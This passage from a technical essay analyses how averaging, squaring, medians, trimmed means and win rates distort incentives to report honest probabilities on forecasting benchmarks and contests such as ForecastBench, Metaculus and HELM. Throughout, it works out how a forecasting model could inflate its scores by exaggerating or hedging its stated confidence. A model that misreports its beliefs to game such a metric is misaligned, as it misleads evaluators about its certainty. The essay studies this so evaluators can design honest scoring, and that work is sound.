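| 100 | 0.702 | under 0.001 |

In the addendum's numerical calculation for the same case, the best forecast is already very close to the truth with ten questions. The gain from misreporting shrinks even faster than the misreport itself, roughly as 1/N², because small misreports have such small effects. ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions, so on this argument the incentive to misreport there is negligible.

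A high item count isn't always enough, though. The expansion assumes that luck moves the mean score only a little compared with its size, and this fails when nearly every item is close to certain, as can happen in a test of rare failures. With 50 independent items and a belief of 0.99 on each, there is a 61% chance that the model's favoured outcome happens every time and reports of 1 earn a perfect index. The best report for these items is exactly 1, which gains about half a point over honest reporting, more than the gain on ten items with a belief of 0.7.

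Correlation between items has a similar effect. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, given what the model knows, the variance of the mean is the same as for

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent items. With a correlation of 0.1, 500 items are worth about ten independent ones, and no number of additional items can raise the figure above ten. The distortion then settles at a small but permanent level. If all the items resolve together, the test is worth one item, and a model with belief 0.7 should report 1 on everything. Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledge that many forecasting questions are not independent, and they rely on ForecastBench's spread of subjects and time horizons to keep the effective number high.

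### Who has a reason to care

The institute's mistake didn't change the ForecastBench ranking. Once the outcomes are known, each model has one mean Brier score, and the model with the lowest score has the highest index. A developer who tests two checkpoints on the same items will also choose the same one under either measure. An increasing transformation matters only to someone who maximizes the *expected* transformed number, because the expectation averages over possible results, and a curved scale changes how much the good and bad ones count. The index does preserve the order of the models, but the original post was wrong to infer from this that it also preserves the incentive to be honest.

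A developer can maximize the expected index without meaning to if she runs many short tests, computes the index for each and picks the checkpoint with the highest average. That average estimates the expected index on a short test, so it favours the bolder checkpoint even if she runs thousands of tests. With one question per test, she would be averaging the linear score. She can avoid this bias by pooling all the items, averaging their Brier scores and converting that average to the index.

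Averaging after the conversion can also change the ranking. Suppose Model A has a Brier score of 0.04 on one category of questions and 0.25 on another, and Model B has 0.14 on both. If the categories count equally, Model B has the better mean Brier score, 0.14 against 0.145. But Model A's indices of 80% and 50% average 65%, while Model B's average is 62.6%, so Model A ranks higher on the index.

The choice of scale also affects projections from trends. The Forecasting Research Institute had fitted a straight line to the progress of the best AI systems and extended it to the superforecasters' level. With the same data, the projected date for reaching that level was March 2027 on the Brier score and May 2027 on the Brier Index, because progress that is a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters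 on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

### Convex rewards, concave rewards

The same expansion applies to any curved reward. If the reward is convex in the score, variance raises its expected value, so the best report is riskier than reporting the belief. On an ordinary yes-or-no item, this means reporting a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the believed one. If the reward is concave, variance lowers its expected value, so the best report moves from the belief toward one half.

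Under this rule, two common ways to publish an average log score reward opposite kinds of misreporting. *Perplexity*, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, is the exponential of the average log loss, so lower is better. Its reciprocal is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to what happened, so higher is better. The two measures always rank models in the same order. But for N independent yes-or-no items, the best expected geometric mean comes from raising the odds of each belief to the power N/(N − 1), while for perplexity the best power is N/(N + 1). With ten items and a belief of 0.7, the best report is 0.72 for the geometric mean and 0.68 for perplexity. With two items, the best reports are 0.84 and 0.64.

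Human forecasters can bring a concave reward with them. A risk-averse person values each extra dollar less than the one before, so paying her in proportion to a proper score doesn't make her happiness proportional to it. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that for a broad class of strictly proper scores, her best report on a yes-or-no question lies between her belief and one half, and that it moves closer to one half the more risk-averse she is. They give an exact formula for a forecaster whose payment is a constant plus b times the log score and whose utility from a payment x is −exp(−αx), where a larger α means more aversion to risk:

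odds of the best report = (odds of the belief)^(1/(1 + αb))

A forecaster with belief 0.7 does best to report about 0.60 if αb is 1 and about 0.68 if αb is 0.1. This is the perplexity result with αb in place of 1/N.

Their general formula has the same form as the outcome weights that distorted the bank's fraud detector. The forecaster's best report is her belief with each outcome reweighted by the value to her of an extra dollar if that outcome happens. A dollar is worth more to her when her forecast has gone badly, so she shifts probability toward the outcomes she thinks less likely. For any two outcomes, this always shrinks the ratio of the larger probability to the smaller, but with three or more outcomes it doesn't always move every probability closer to an equal share. In one of their examples, the beliefs are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, and the best report for the first outcome is about 0.35,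 which overshoots one third.

The size of the effect depends on the stakes relative to the forecaster's risk tolerance, which is 1/α in the formula above. In *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, Bickel (2007) scaled three proper scores so that certainty in the right answer earns 1 and an even spread of probability earns 0. The best report fell short of the belief by up to about 0.20 when the tolerance was 1, and by less than 0.04 when it was 10. The log score usually caused the least distortion. Bickel also cites a 1971 calculation by Murphy and Winkler, with a different utility function, in which a forecaster with belief 0.9 should report only 0.64. In 1970, Murphy and Winkler had found that the best reports for people who like risk move toward 0 or 1 instead.

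A longer test reduces this hedging only if the stakes per item fall. If the forecaster with exponential utility answers N independent questions for a fixed amount per question, she should hedge each report as much as she would on a single question. If a fixed budget covers the whole test, b falls as 1/N and the hedging fades. The Brier Index behaves like the fixed budget, since each item's influence on the mean shrinks as the test grows. An evaluator who knew a forecaster's utility function could cancel its effect by applying the inverse function to the score and paying the result, as Bickel notes, but in practice the evaluator is unlikely to know it.

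### Prizes that grow with the square

Forecasting contests often deliberately use a convex reward. Metaculus, a platform that runs tournaments for people and AI systems, computes a Peer score on each question, which is 100 times the difference between a contestant's log score and the average log score of the others. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a contestant's rank depends on the sum of these scores, and their share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

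Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with a $1,000 pool in which a total of 1,200 earns $762 and a total of 600 earns $190, so halving the total cuts the prize to a quarter. The companion post, Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring*, explains that prizes proportional to the total would have spread the money too thinly. In tests on past tournaments, squaring the total gave an average of 21% of the pool to the best forecaster and 73% to the top ten. The post's five criteria for choosing the formula do not include the incentive to report honestly.

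The squared total is convex, so the rule applies. The distortion is extreme in a contest with a single question. Suppose all the rivals report 0.5 and the contestant believes 0.7. She wins money only if the event happens, so she should report as close to 1 as the site allows. Her expected squared score is then more than four times what it would be if she reported 0.7.

With many questions, the effect nearly vanishes. The expected square of a total is the square of its expected value plus its variance, and on a long test the variance is relatively small. For a contestant who expects a total of T, the best report on one question is approximately

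p + p(1 − p) · D/T

where D is the difference between her Peer score if the event happens and her Peer score if it does not. Metaculus ran a $50,000 contest for AI bots in early 2026 with 297 scored questions, and the winner's total was about 5,442. A bot that expected that total, with a belief of 0.7 against rivals who all reported 0.4, should have reported about 0.705. Metaculus also runs a two-week contest of about 60 questions for $1,000. With the same average score per question, the best report there would be about 0.72.

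Here a contestant gains by moving her report away from her rivals' reports, which can mean moving it toward one half. If she reports the same probability as everyone else, her Peer score is zero whatever happens, so copying them is the safe choice. If she believes 0.6 and they report 0.8, the square rewards a report slightly below 0.6.

Metaculus calls its method "essentially proper" for a large enough number of independent questions, and the calculation supports this for contestants who expect a high total. Metaculus also gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others, which limits the variance from related bets. But the incentive to misreport has T in its denominator, so it is much stronger for a contestant who expects a total near zero. Good luck could win her a prize, and she has little to lose from bad luck because she was unlikely to win one anyway.

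The fixed pool reverses the incentive for a dominant leader. A contestant with a positive total S gets a share of S²/(S² + C), where C is the sum of the squares of her rivals' positive totals. With C held fixed, this curve bends upward until her share reaches a quarter of the pool and downward after that. The contestant with $762 out of $1,000 would therefore do better to play safe.

Before March 2024, Metaculus used the exponential of a total score, multiplied by a measure of participation. If the total is a sum of natural-log scores, its exponential is the product of the probabilities that the contestant gave to what happened. For independent questions, the expected product is the product of the expected linear scores, so the best report on every question is 0 or 1, however many questions there are. Dividing the result among contestants complicates the real incentive, but with the exponential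 of a total, adding questions doesn't protect honesty the way it does with a square.

Paying in proportion to the total, rather than its square, would still leave a bend at zero, where losses stop counting. Manifold's *Trading tournament payouts*, a design note from a prediction-market site, describes the same problem. Traders can lose money on the markets but can't receive a negative prize, so they gain by making larger and more concentrated bets. The note proposes adjusting each trader's profit for volatility and for how much of the tournament the trader covered.

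## Taking the median or a trimmed mean

The Brier Index and the squared prize start from a mean or a total, which a few unusual items can dominate. Under the log score, one confident mistake can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts. Lecture notes on robust regression from the University of Edinburgh warn that, for the same reason, a single mislabelled example can distort a whole model. Two standard summaries reduce the influence of such items. The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the scores from one or both ends and averages the rest.

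Medians and trimmed means can work very well. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, scattered 30 points around a line with a slope of 1 and added a distant cluster of 20 bad points. The usual way to fit a line, which minimizes the mean squared error, gave a slope of −0.47. Minimizing the median squared error gave 0.97. *Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (2026) reports a similar result for trimming. A model learned to tell handwritten 0s from 1s using 2,000 images, and its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 89.3% when the researchers flipped 1% of the labels. A version that could ignore the worst 5% of the examples was 98.4% accurate despite the flipped labels.

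### From the Atari median to the interquartile mean

AI researchers have debated these summaries mostly in the context of video games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) describes a platform for testing learning agents on Atari games. Points in different games aren't comparable, so researchers rescale scores before combining them. Even after rescaling, one method had a much better average than its rivals entirely because of its results in a single game, Zaxxon. The median was less sensitive to such outliers. Reporting the median *human-normalized score*, where 0 is random play and 1 is the level of a human reference player, later became common.

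The median ignores most differences between scores far from the middle. *The Reactor* (2017) gives the example of Montezuma's Revenge, which was very hard for the agents of the time. An agent that scored 0 there got the same median as one that scored 2,500, because both scores were below human level and the typical median was above it. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) adds that an agent can get a high median and a poor mean if its developers tune it for the games near the median.

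Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, note that an agent can score zero on nearly half the games without affecting its median. They also trained five algorithms 100 times each on a suite of 26 games and found that the median varied a lot from run to run. Reliable comparisons needed about 50 to 100 runs, but researchers usually did 3 to 10. They recommended the *interquartile mean*, a trimmed mean that pools the scores from all runs and games, drops the bottom and top quarters, and averages the middle half. Unlike the median, it falls sharply if an agent fails on nearly half the games, and researchers can use it to detect a given improvement with far fewer runs.

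Their advice is still influential in this field. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, repeats it, and *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses the interquartile mean because agents do so well at Breakout, Boxing and Krull that those games would inflate a plain average. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports the mean, the median and the interquartile mean, along with the average shortfall from human level. The choice of statistic can change how algorithms rank. In *NASDAQ* (2026), an older algorithm called SPR has a higher median than the new one (0.42 against 0.34) but a lower mean (0.65 against 0.93).

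Plain means are common elsewhere. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) averages task scores on four tests of agents that operate a computer, and counts a missing result as zero. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) averages Brier scores over questions from a sample of 3,000 prediction markets. The Atari researchers had good statistical reasons for adopting the interquartile mean, but an evaluator of forecasts who applies it to the scores of individual yes-or-no questions will reward exaggeration.

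### Why the median rewards certainty

Suppose a model has a belief of 0.7 on each of many independent items. If it reports 0.7 each time, about 70% of its Brier scores are 0.09 and the rest are 0.49, so the median is 0.09. If it reports 1 each time, about 70% of the scores are 0 and the rest are 1, so the median is a perfect 0. But the mean worsens from 0.21 to 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 the model would get by reporting 0.5 on everything.

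The same thing happens with beliefs other than 0.7, and with beliefs that vary across items. Any model whose belief is on the correct side of 0.5 for more than half the items can get a perfect median score by rounding all its reports to 0 or 1. A model that is right on 51% of items then ties with one that is right on 99%.

A theorem in Rousseeuw's paper gives the same result. The single number that minimizes the median squared error is the midpoint of the shortest interval that covers just over half of the data. If 70% of the data are 1s and the rest are 0s, that interval is the single point 1.

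On a small test, luck gives the model some reason to hold back. Take an odd number of items, and suppose the model gives the same report r, above one half, on all of them. The median score is (1 − r)² if most of the events happen and r² if most of them don't. If P is the probability that most of them happen, the expected median is

P(1 − r)² + (1 − P)r²

This is also the expected Brier score of a forecaster with belief P on a single item, so the best report is P. For a belief of 0.7, the results are:

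| Independent items | Best report | Expected median, honest reports | Expected median, best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 101 | over 0.999 | 0.09 | under 0.0001 |

A longer test therefore makes the problem worse, whereas it reduced the distortion with the Brier Index. As items are added, the index converges to a function of the mean score, and honest reports give the best mean. The median instead converges to the score on a typical item, where the outcome the model favours happens. Reporting certainty hurts the median only if most of the events go the other way, and extra items make that less likely.

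Correlation also has the opposite effect from before. If all the items resolve the same way, their scores are equal, so the median equals the mean and the best report is 0.7 however many items there are.

The median can also leave a model with no reason to be careful on a large part of the test. Suppose its belief is 0.95 on 60% of the items and 0.6 on the rest. If it reports 1 on the first group, it scores 0, the best possible score, on about 57% of the whole test. The median is then 0 whatever it reports on the other items, even random numbers. Similarly, a model can score zero on nearly half the Atari games without lowering its median.

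### Trimming one end or both

A trimmed mean uses more of the scores than a median, and the distortion is milder. Suppose again that there are many independent items, that the model has the same belief p on all of them, and that both p and the report r are above one half. The favoured outcome happens on a share p of the items (the hits), and these get the better scores. Dropping a share a of the scores from each end removes that many hits and that many misses. Hits then make up a share p − a out of the remaining 1 − 2a, so the trimmed mean equals the expected score of a forecaster whose belief is

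q = (p − a) / (1 − 2a)

With a strictly proper score such as the Brier score, the best report is therefore q. If misses make up at most a share a of the items, trimming removes all of them and the best report is 1. The results for beliefs below one half are symmetric.

The interquartile mean has a = 0.25. A model with belief 0.7 then has an effective target of 0.9. Honest reports give a trimmed mean of 0.13 and reports of 0.9 give 0.09, although the ordinary mean gets worse, from 0.21 to 0.25. Lighter trimming does less damage:

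| Share dropped from each end | Best report, belief 0.6 | Best report, belief 0.7 | Best report, belief 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Almost 50% (the median) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures are for a very long test, and a short test again distorts reports less. The best report for a belief of 0.7 is 0.78 with four items and one score dropped from each end, and 0.86 with 20 items and five dropped from each end.

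Dropping only the worst scores pushes reports further toward 0 or 1. If a share b of the scores is dropped, the effective target is p/(1 − b), so a model with belief 0.7 should report 0.93 when the worst quarter is dropped. Dropping only the best scores, as an evaluator might do to concentrate on failures, rewards hedging. When the best quarter is dropped, a model with belief 0.7 should report 0.6, and one with any belief between 0.375 and 0.625 should report 0.5.

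Trimming also weakens the log score's main defence against false certainty, its infinite penalty for a report of 1 that turns out wrong. Suppose a model's belief is 0.9 on each of 100 independent items, but it reports 1 on all of them. About ten of its scores should then be infinitely bad, but the interquartile mean drops the worst 25, so the result is a perfect 0 unless more than 25 items go wrong. The chance of that is below one in ten thousand. Even this chance makes the expected result minus infinity, so the report with the best expected result is just short of 1. But a developer who tries a few dozen checkpoints and keeps the one with the best result will almost certainly never see the penalty.

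Statisticians face the same problem when fitting models to yes-or-no data, for example to estimate a firm's probability of bankruptcy. The usual method finds the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most likely, which amounts to maximizing the average log score. Čížek (2006), in *Trimmed Likelihood-based Estimation in Binary Regression Models*, proves that if the method also drops any fixed share of the least likely outcomes, the true coefficients are in general no longer the best ones. To avoid this, trimming would have to treat a case the same way whether its outcome was yes or no. Dropping the least likely outcomes instead discards a case only if its outcome was surprising. The remaining yes and no cases may then no longer overlap, in which case a model can fit them best with probabilities of 0 and 1.

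Copas (1988) had already noticed that fitting methods designed to resist outliers gave larger coefficients than the usual method, and therefore probabilities closer to 0 or 1. The coefficients needed shrinking afterwards to correct this error.

### Wrong answers and bad luck

The argument for trimming depends on the worst scores coming from contamination. In Rousseeuw's example they did, because he had added the 20 bad points himself. With handwritten digits, contamination is a reasonable guess, since hardly anyone would mistake a 0 for a 1, so a confident miss is probably a labelling error. In forecasting, however, a well-calibrated model whose belief is 0.7 should be on the wrong side 30% of the time. Those misses are the only evidence that 0.7 was a better report than 1, so an evaluator who discards them can't tell which report was better.

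The formula for q shows how much of the answer key would have to be wrong to justify trimming. Suppose each recorded answer is wrong with probability a, independently of everything else. A model that gives an event a probability of p should then give the *recorded* answer "yes" a probability of a + (1 − 2a)p. Substituting this for p in the formula gives exactly p. So with equal beliefs on a long test, dropping a share a of the scores from each end rewards honest reports about the event if a share a of the answers are wrong. For the interquartile mean, a quarter of the answers would have to be wrong.

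If the evaluator expects about 1% of the answers in the key to be wrong, she can build that error rate into the score and keep every item. Under the log score, she converts each report r into 0.01 + 0.98r, the probability it implies for a recorded "yes", and scores that number. Honest reports are best if her 1% is right, and the worst possible score is about −4.6 instead of minus infinity. Copas proposed a model of this kind, in which a few outcomes are misrecorded. If the answer key has no errors, the adjustment does little harm, because the best report for a belief of 0.7 is 0.704. The Brier score hardly needs this adjustment, since one wrong answer in a test of 1,000 can't move the mean by more than 0.001.

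Čížek's repaired method drops the observations with the most extreme predicted probabilities, regardless of their outcomes. In simulations with 100 observations, corrupting 5% of the data with distant outliers raised the mean squared error of the usual method from 0.26 to 2.04, but raised that of the repaired method only from 1.01 to 1.04. On clean data, however, the repaired method's error was almost four times as large as the usual method's, which is a serious drawback if the data are mostly fine.

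This repair suits someone fitting a model with a few coefficients. It isn't safe for scoring a model that can report any value on each question, for the same reason that letting a model skip questions isn't safe. If the evaluator drops the most extreme quarter of the reports, the model scores best by reporting 1 on the questions it has the least information about, so that they are left out of the average. To be safe, she has to decide which questions to remove without using the reports or the outcomes. For example, she could remove questions whose wording reviewers found ambiguous before the test began.

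A median may not make a leaderboard much harder to rig, either. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put the model ahead of more than 4,500 others. For a typical model, the number was 13 when the leaderboard ranked by the mean and 12 when it ranked by the median.

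### When the scores are already averages

An Atari agent has no belief to misreport, because it chooses moves and doesn't state probabilities. In the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, the score for each run was already an average over 100 episodes of play. Using a median there may lead developers to neglect the hardest games, but it doesn't encourage false confidence.

The averaging matters more than the lack of probabilities, though. If each score came from a single attempt, a strategy that scored 1 on 60% of attempts and 0 on the rest would have a higher median than one that always scored 0.9. A model using that strategy takes the same gamble as one reporting a probability of 1 when it believes 0.7, but through its actions instead of its report.

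For a benchmark of forecasts divided into tasks, the incentive depends on how many items each task contains. Suppose there are many tasks with m independent items each, and the evaluator averages the Brier scores within each task and then takes the median of these averages. The model's belief is 0.7 throughout, and it gives the same report everywhere. A task with h hits has the average score

(h/m)(1 − r)² + (1 − h/m)r²

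The median score belongs to a task with the median number of hits, so the best report is that number divided by m. With one item per task, the best report is 1, as before. With two items, the median task has one hit and the best report is 0.5, so the distortion can change direction. The best report is 0.8 with five items, 0.7 with ten, and 0.72 with 25. The median of a count like this never differs from its mean by more than 0.7, so the best report is within 0.7/m of the belief. With 100 items per task, the gap is at most 0.007.

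Adding more items to each task reduces this gap, as long as the items are reasonably independent, but adding more tasks doesn't. Corani and colleagues saw the median improve in the same way when they gave each of their simulated time series a longer test. Čížek mentions a similar exception for trimmed fitting, which can work if the data contain many observations at every point.

Even when every task is long, a median across tasks gives only a weak incentive to report honestly on some of them. Once luck has averaged out, honest reports give each task its best possible score, so no other policy can give a better median. But the score on a task far from the middle can get much worse without changing the median, so a model might lose nothing by misreporting on its hardest tasks, though it wouldn't gain anything either. An interquartile mean across tasks has the same problem with scores in the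 top and bottom quarters, but a plain mean does not.

Medians of other quantities can be harmless. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, compares the number of actions an agent takes on a level with a human baseline. The baseline comes from the upper-median person among those who completed the level, such as the third best of five, so the agent's results can't change it. The "median" Brier scores in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) are averages over questions. Lu asked each model for five forecasts on every question and scored the median forecast. OpenAI's o3 got 0.135 this way and 0.136 when Lu used the mean of the five forecasts.

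## Counting wins or averaging ranks item by item

A median still requires all the scores to be in the same units. An evaluator who has accuracy on one test, a word-overlap score on another and sales errors in dollars on a third can avoid this problem by recording only which model did better on each test. A model's *win rate* is the share of these comparisons it wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. Its *mean rank* is its average position across the tests, where 1 is best. Both measures compare the models separately on each item or task, unlike a leaderboard that ranks them once by total score.

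### Why evaluators count wins

Counting wins removes the need for a scaling factor, and no single task can dominate the result. A disastrous score on one task counts as one loss, the same as a narrow defeat. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting An Empirical Analysis of Multiple Estimators*, make the standard case that mean ranks resist outliers and don't assume that errors follow a bell curve. They also warn that ranks can magnify small differences.

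Their own results mildly favour ranks. For each of 3,111 real time series, they tried to pick the best of 50 candidate models based on the models' performance on several stretches of past data. Averaging each model's ranks over those stretches worked about as well as averaging its errors. However, the forecasts were single numbers, not probabilities.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) made the win rate familiar to language model developers through HELM, its family of public leaderboards. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) had to combine tests with different metrics, such as exact-match accuracy for multiple-choice questions and BLEU-4, a measure of word overlap, for translations. They considered a plain average easy to understand but "dubious semantically", and chose the mean win rate instead. They acknowledged that it can't be interpreted in isolation,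 because it depends on which other models are in the comparison.

Forecasters of time series use the same statistic. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, compare models on 100 tasks, from electricity prices to hospital admissions. A model's average win rate W is the chance that it has a lower error than a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. With M models in the comparison,

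mean rank = 1 + (M − 1)(1 − W)

so ordering models by mean rank and by win rate always gives the same result. The leading model, Chronos-2, has a win rate of 91.4% among 21 models, which corresponds to a mean rank of about 2.7. Shchur and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry scores, the basis of Elo-style ratings, also give the same order when every model faces every other on every task.

They publish a second number because the win rate ignores the size of the differences and changes when new models join. This is a skill score, based on the geometric mean of a model's errors relative to those of a simple baseline. The two can disagree about which model is better:

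| Model | Average win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |

FlowState wins most often of the three but reduces error the least. Later papers that use the benchmark don't always report wins first. For example, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), which describes a general model for tabular data, reports a skill score that ranks the model sixth among 29 methods.

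### Why HELM stopped

Stanford CRFM (2025) dropped the mean win rate when it launched HELM Capabilities, a newer leaderboard with five tests. It now ranks models by their mean score, after converting the one test with a 1-to-10 scale to a 0-to-1 scale. It made the change because the win rate depends on which models are compared, and because small variations in the scores can reverse ranks and so change the win rate a lot.

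The results of a later leaderboard, HELM Long Context, show the size of both effects. It has five tests of 100 questions each, and Stanford CRFM published the mean scores of 11 models. The win rates below are calculated from the same published scores, for the five models with the highest means:

| Model | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 65% |
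| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 70% |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 72% |

GPT-4.1 comes first on both measures, but GPT-4.1 mini comes second on mean score and Llama 4 Maverick comes second on win rate. On one test, three models scored 0.216, 0.215 and 0.214. If GPT-4.1, the lowest of the three, had scored 0.003 more, its mean score would have risen by less than 0.001, but its win rate would have risen by 4 percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini has a lower win rate than Palmyra X5, but it would have had a higher one if the leaderboard had left out Meta's two Llama 4 models.

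A mean score has the opposite weakness. On HELM Capabilities, Gemini 2.0 Flash came first mainly because of a high score on one mathematics test, while other models led on the remaining four tests. Stanford CRFM evidently considered this the lesser problem, since its Long Context and Arabic leaderboards also use mean scores. The documentation for Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* says the project entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026.

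Neither reason concerns honesty. HELM Lite had dropped its predecessor's calibration measure because many newer models didn't expose their probabilities, so models on these leaderboards had little opportunity to misreport them. The win rate has a more serious defect when models do report probabilities and the evaluator counts wins on single questions.

### What a win on one item rewards

When two models forecast the same yes-or-no item under any strictly proper score, the higher report scores better if the event happens, and the lower one scores better if it doesn't. The winner therefore depends only on the outcome and on which report is higher.

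A model might assign an event a probability of 0.6 while its rival reports 0.9. If the model honestly reports 0.6, it wins only if the event doesn't happen, which has a probability of 40% by its own estimate. If it reports 0.95, it wins if the event happens, which has a probability of 60%. By the same estimate, exaggerating worsens its expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.36. That is worse than the rival's expected score of 0.33, but the model is still more likely than the rival to win.

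A natural way to judge a forecaster is to count how often it beats the market price. A model with no information of its own can do very well on this measure by copying every price and moving it 0.01 further from one half. If the market is well calibrated and prices the more likely outcome at 0.8 on every question, the model beats the market on 80% of the questions, but its expected Brier score is worse by 0.0001.

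Usually a model has to report before it can see its rivals' reports. Let G(r) be the probability that the rival's report is below r, and suppose for now that ties are negligible and that the rival knows nothing useful that the model doesn't. The model wins if the event happens and the rival is below r, or if the event doesn't happen and the rival is above r:

chance of winning = p·G(r) + (1 − p)·(1 − G(r)) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·G(r)

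G(r) never decreases as r rises, so the best report is 1 when p is above one half, because 2p − 1 is then positive, and 0 when p is below one half. The best report is therefore 1 whether the belief is 0.51 or 0.99.

If the rival's report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then G(r) = r, and the chance of winning is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r), which is the improper linear score. Other distributions of the rival's report change how much the model gains from each change in its own report, but not which report is best.

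A better-informed rival doesn't change the target either, as long as the event is more likely when the rival's report is higher. Raising the model's report r slightly matters only when the rival's report is just above r. It then turns a loss into a win if the event happens, and a win into a loss if it doesn't. Raising r therefore helps if the event is more likely than not given the rival's report, and hurts if it is less likely than not. As r goes from 0 to 1, the chance of winning first falls and then rises, so the best report is either 0, which wins with probability 1 − p, or 1, which wins with probability p.

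### The same pay as right-or-wrong grading

A model that always reports 0 or 1 beats a less certain rival exactly when its report is correct. Its win rate therefore equals its accuracy, as it would under right-or-wrong grading. This holds whether the evaluator started from the Brier score, the log score or another strictly proper score. Even the log score's infinite penalty for reporting 1 when the event doesn't happen becomes a single loss when wins are counted.

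Counting wins is worse for an honest model than right-or-wrong grading. Under right-or-wrong grading, if the model's belief is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns as much as reporting 1, so honesty is at least one of the best policies. When the evaluator counts wins, reporting 0.7 does strictly worse than reporting 1 whenever the rival might report something between the two.

When models are scored by wins on single items, the incentive to exaggerate is the same with one item or a million. The number of wins is a sum with one term for each item, so the proof that a plain average preserves incentives applies to it. But each term is an improper score, because "1 if the model beats its rival, 0 if not" has replaced the Brier score, so the sum preserves the incentive to exaggerate. By contrast, as the test grows, the distortion shrinks with the Brier Index and gets worse with the median. A developer who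 keeps the checkpoint with the most wins, or who uses wins as a training reward, is selecting for reports of 0 and 1 at any test size.

If every competitor responds to the incentive, they all end up reporting certainty. Two models with a belief of 0.7 might start by reporting 0.7 and 0.71. The second wins 70% of the time until the first moves to 0.72, and so on up to 1. Both then report 1 and tie on every such item, so their reports no longer show how sure they are. Neither can gain by lowering its report alone, because a lower report would win only 30% of the time and a tie counts as half a win.

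Requiring a minimum margin for a win makes the exaggeration larger. Suppose both models estimate an event's probability at 0.7 and the rival reports that estimate. If the event happens, a report of 0.71 wins. But if a win requires a Brier score at least 0.05 lower than the rival's, the model has to report at least 0.8.

Some evaluators count only first places on each item and split the credit when models tie, which can reward a model for reporting something different from its rivals. Suppose a model's actual estimate of an event's probability is 0.6 and two rivals both report 1. If the model also reports 1, all three tie whether or not the event happens, and it gets a third of a first place. If it reports anything lower, it is alone in first place whenever the event doesn't happen, so its expected share is 0.4 of a first place. Under an ordinary win rate, which counts each rival separately,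 it does better to report 1 and tie with both.

### An honest forecast that loses most of its contests

A win rate can also mislead an evaluator when nobody is trying to exploit it. Corani and colleagues studied this in the same simulation that showed the problem with relative scores. The outcomes come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1). One model forecasts this distribution exactly, and the other forecasts N(0, 0.85²), which has the right centre but is too narrow. On each of the 100,000 test sets, the researchers ranked the better score 1 and the worse score 2, then averaged the ranks.

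They did this with three proper scores. One was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which judges the whole distribution. The others were quantile scores, which judge a single percentile of the forecast. The mean ranks of the true model were:

| Points in each test set | CRPS | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.91 |
| 28 | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.37 |

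With two models, a mean rank above 1.5 means losing more often than winning. For the 99th percentile, the true model lost 91% of contests with four points per set and 58% with 28 points. It won most contests only with 100 points. The true model had the better mean score in all nine cases.

The quantile score for the 99th percentile gives a penalty of 0.02 for each unit by which the forecast is too high and 1.98 for each unit by which it is too low. The forecasts are 2.33 from the true model and 1.98 from the narrow one. Most outcomes are below both forecasts, and on those points the narrow model's penalty is about 0.007 smaller because its forecast is closer. Only about 2.4% of outcomes are above the narrow model's forecast of 1.98, but there its penalty can be up to 0.69 larger than the true model's, a difference roughly 100 times as big. In a set of four points, the chance that no outcome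 is above 1.98 is about 91%, and such sets account for nearly all of the narrow model's wins.

Corani and colleagues compare the mean score and the mean rank using the difference between the two models' scores on each test set. Choosing by mean score means choosing by the average of these differences. The mean rank depends only on whether more than half of them favour one model, which amounts to choosing by the median difference. The average and the median can favour different models when many small gains for one model are offset by a few large losses. The individual scores were far more lopsided for the 99th percentile than for the CRPS, with a skewness of 18.3 compared with 1.9, where anything above 5 is extreme.

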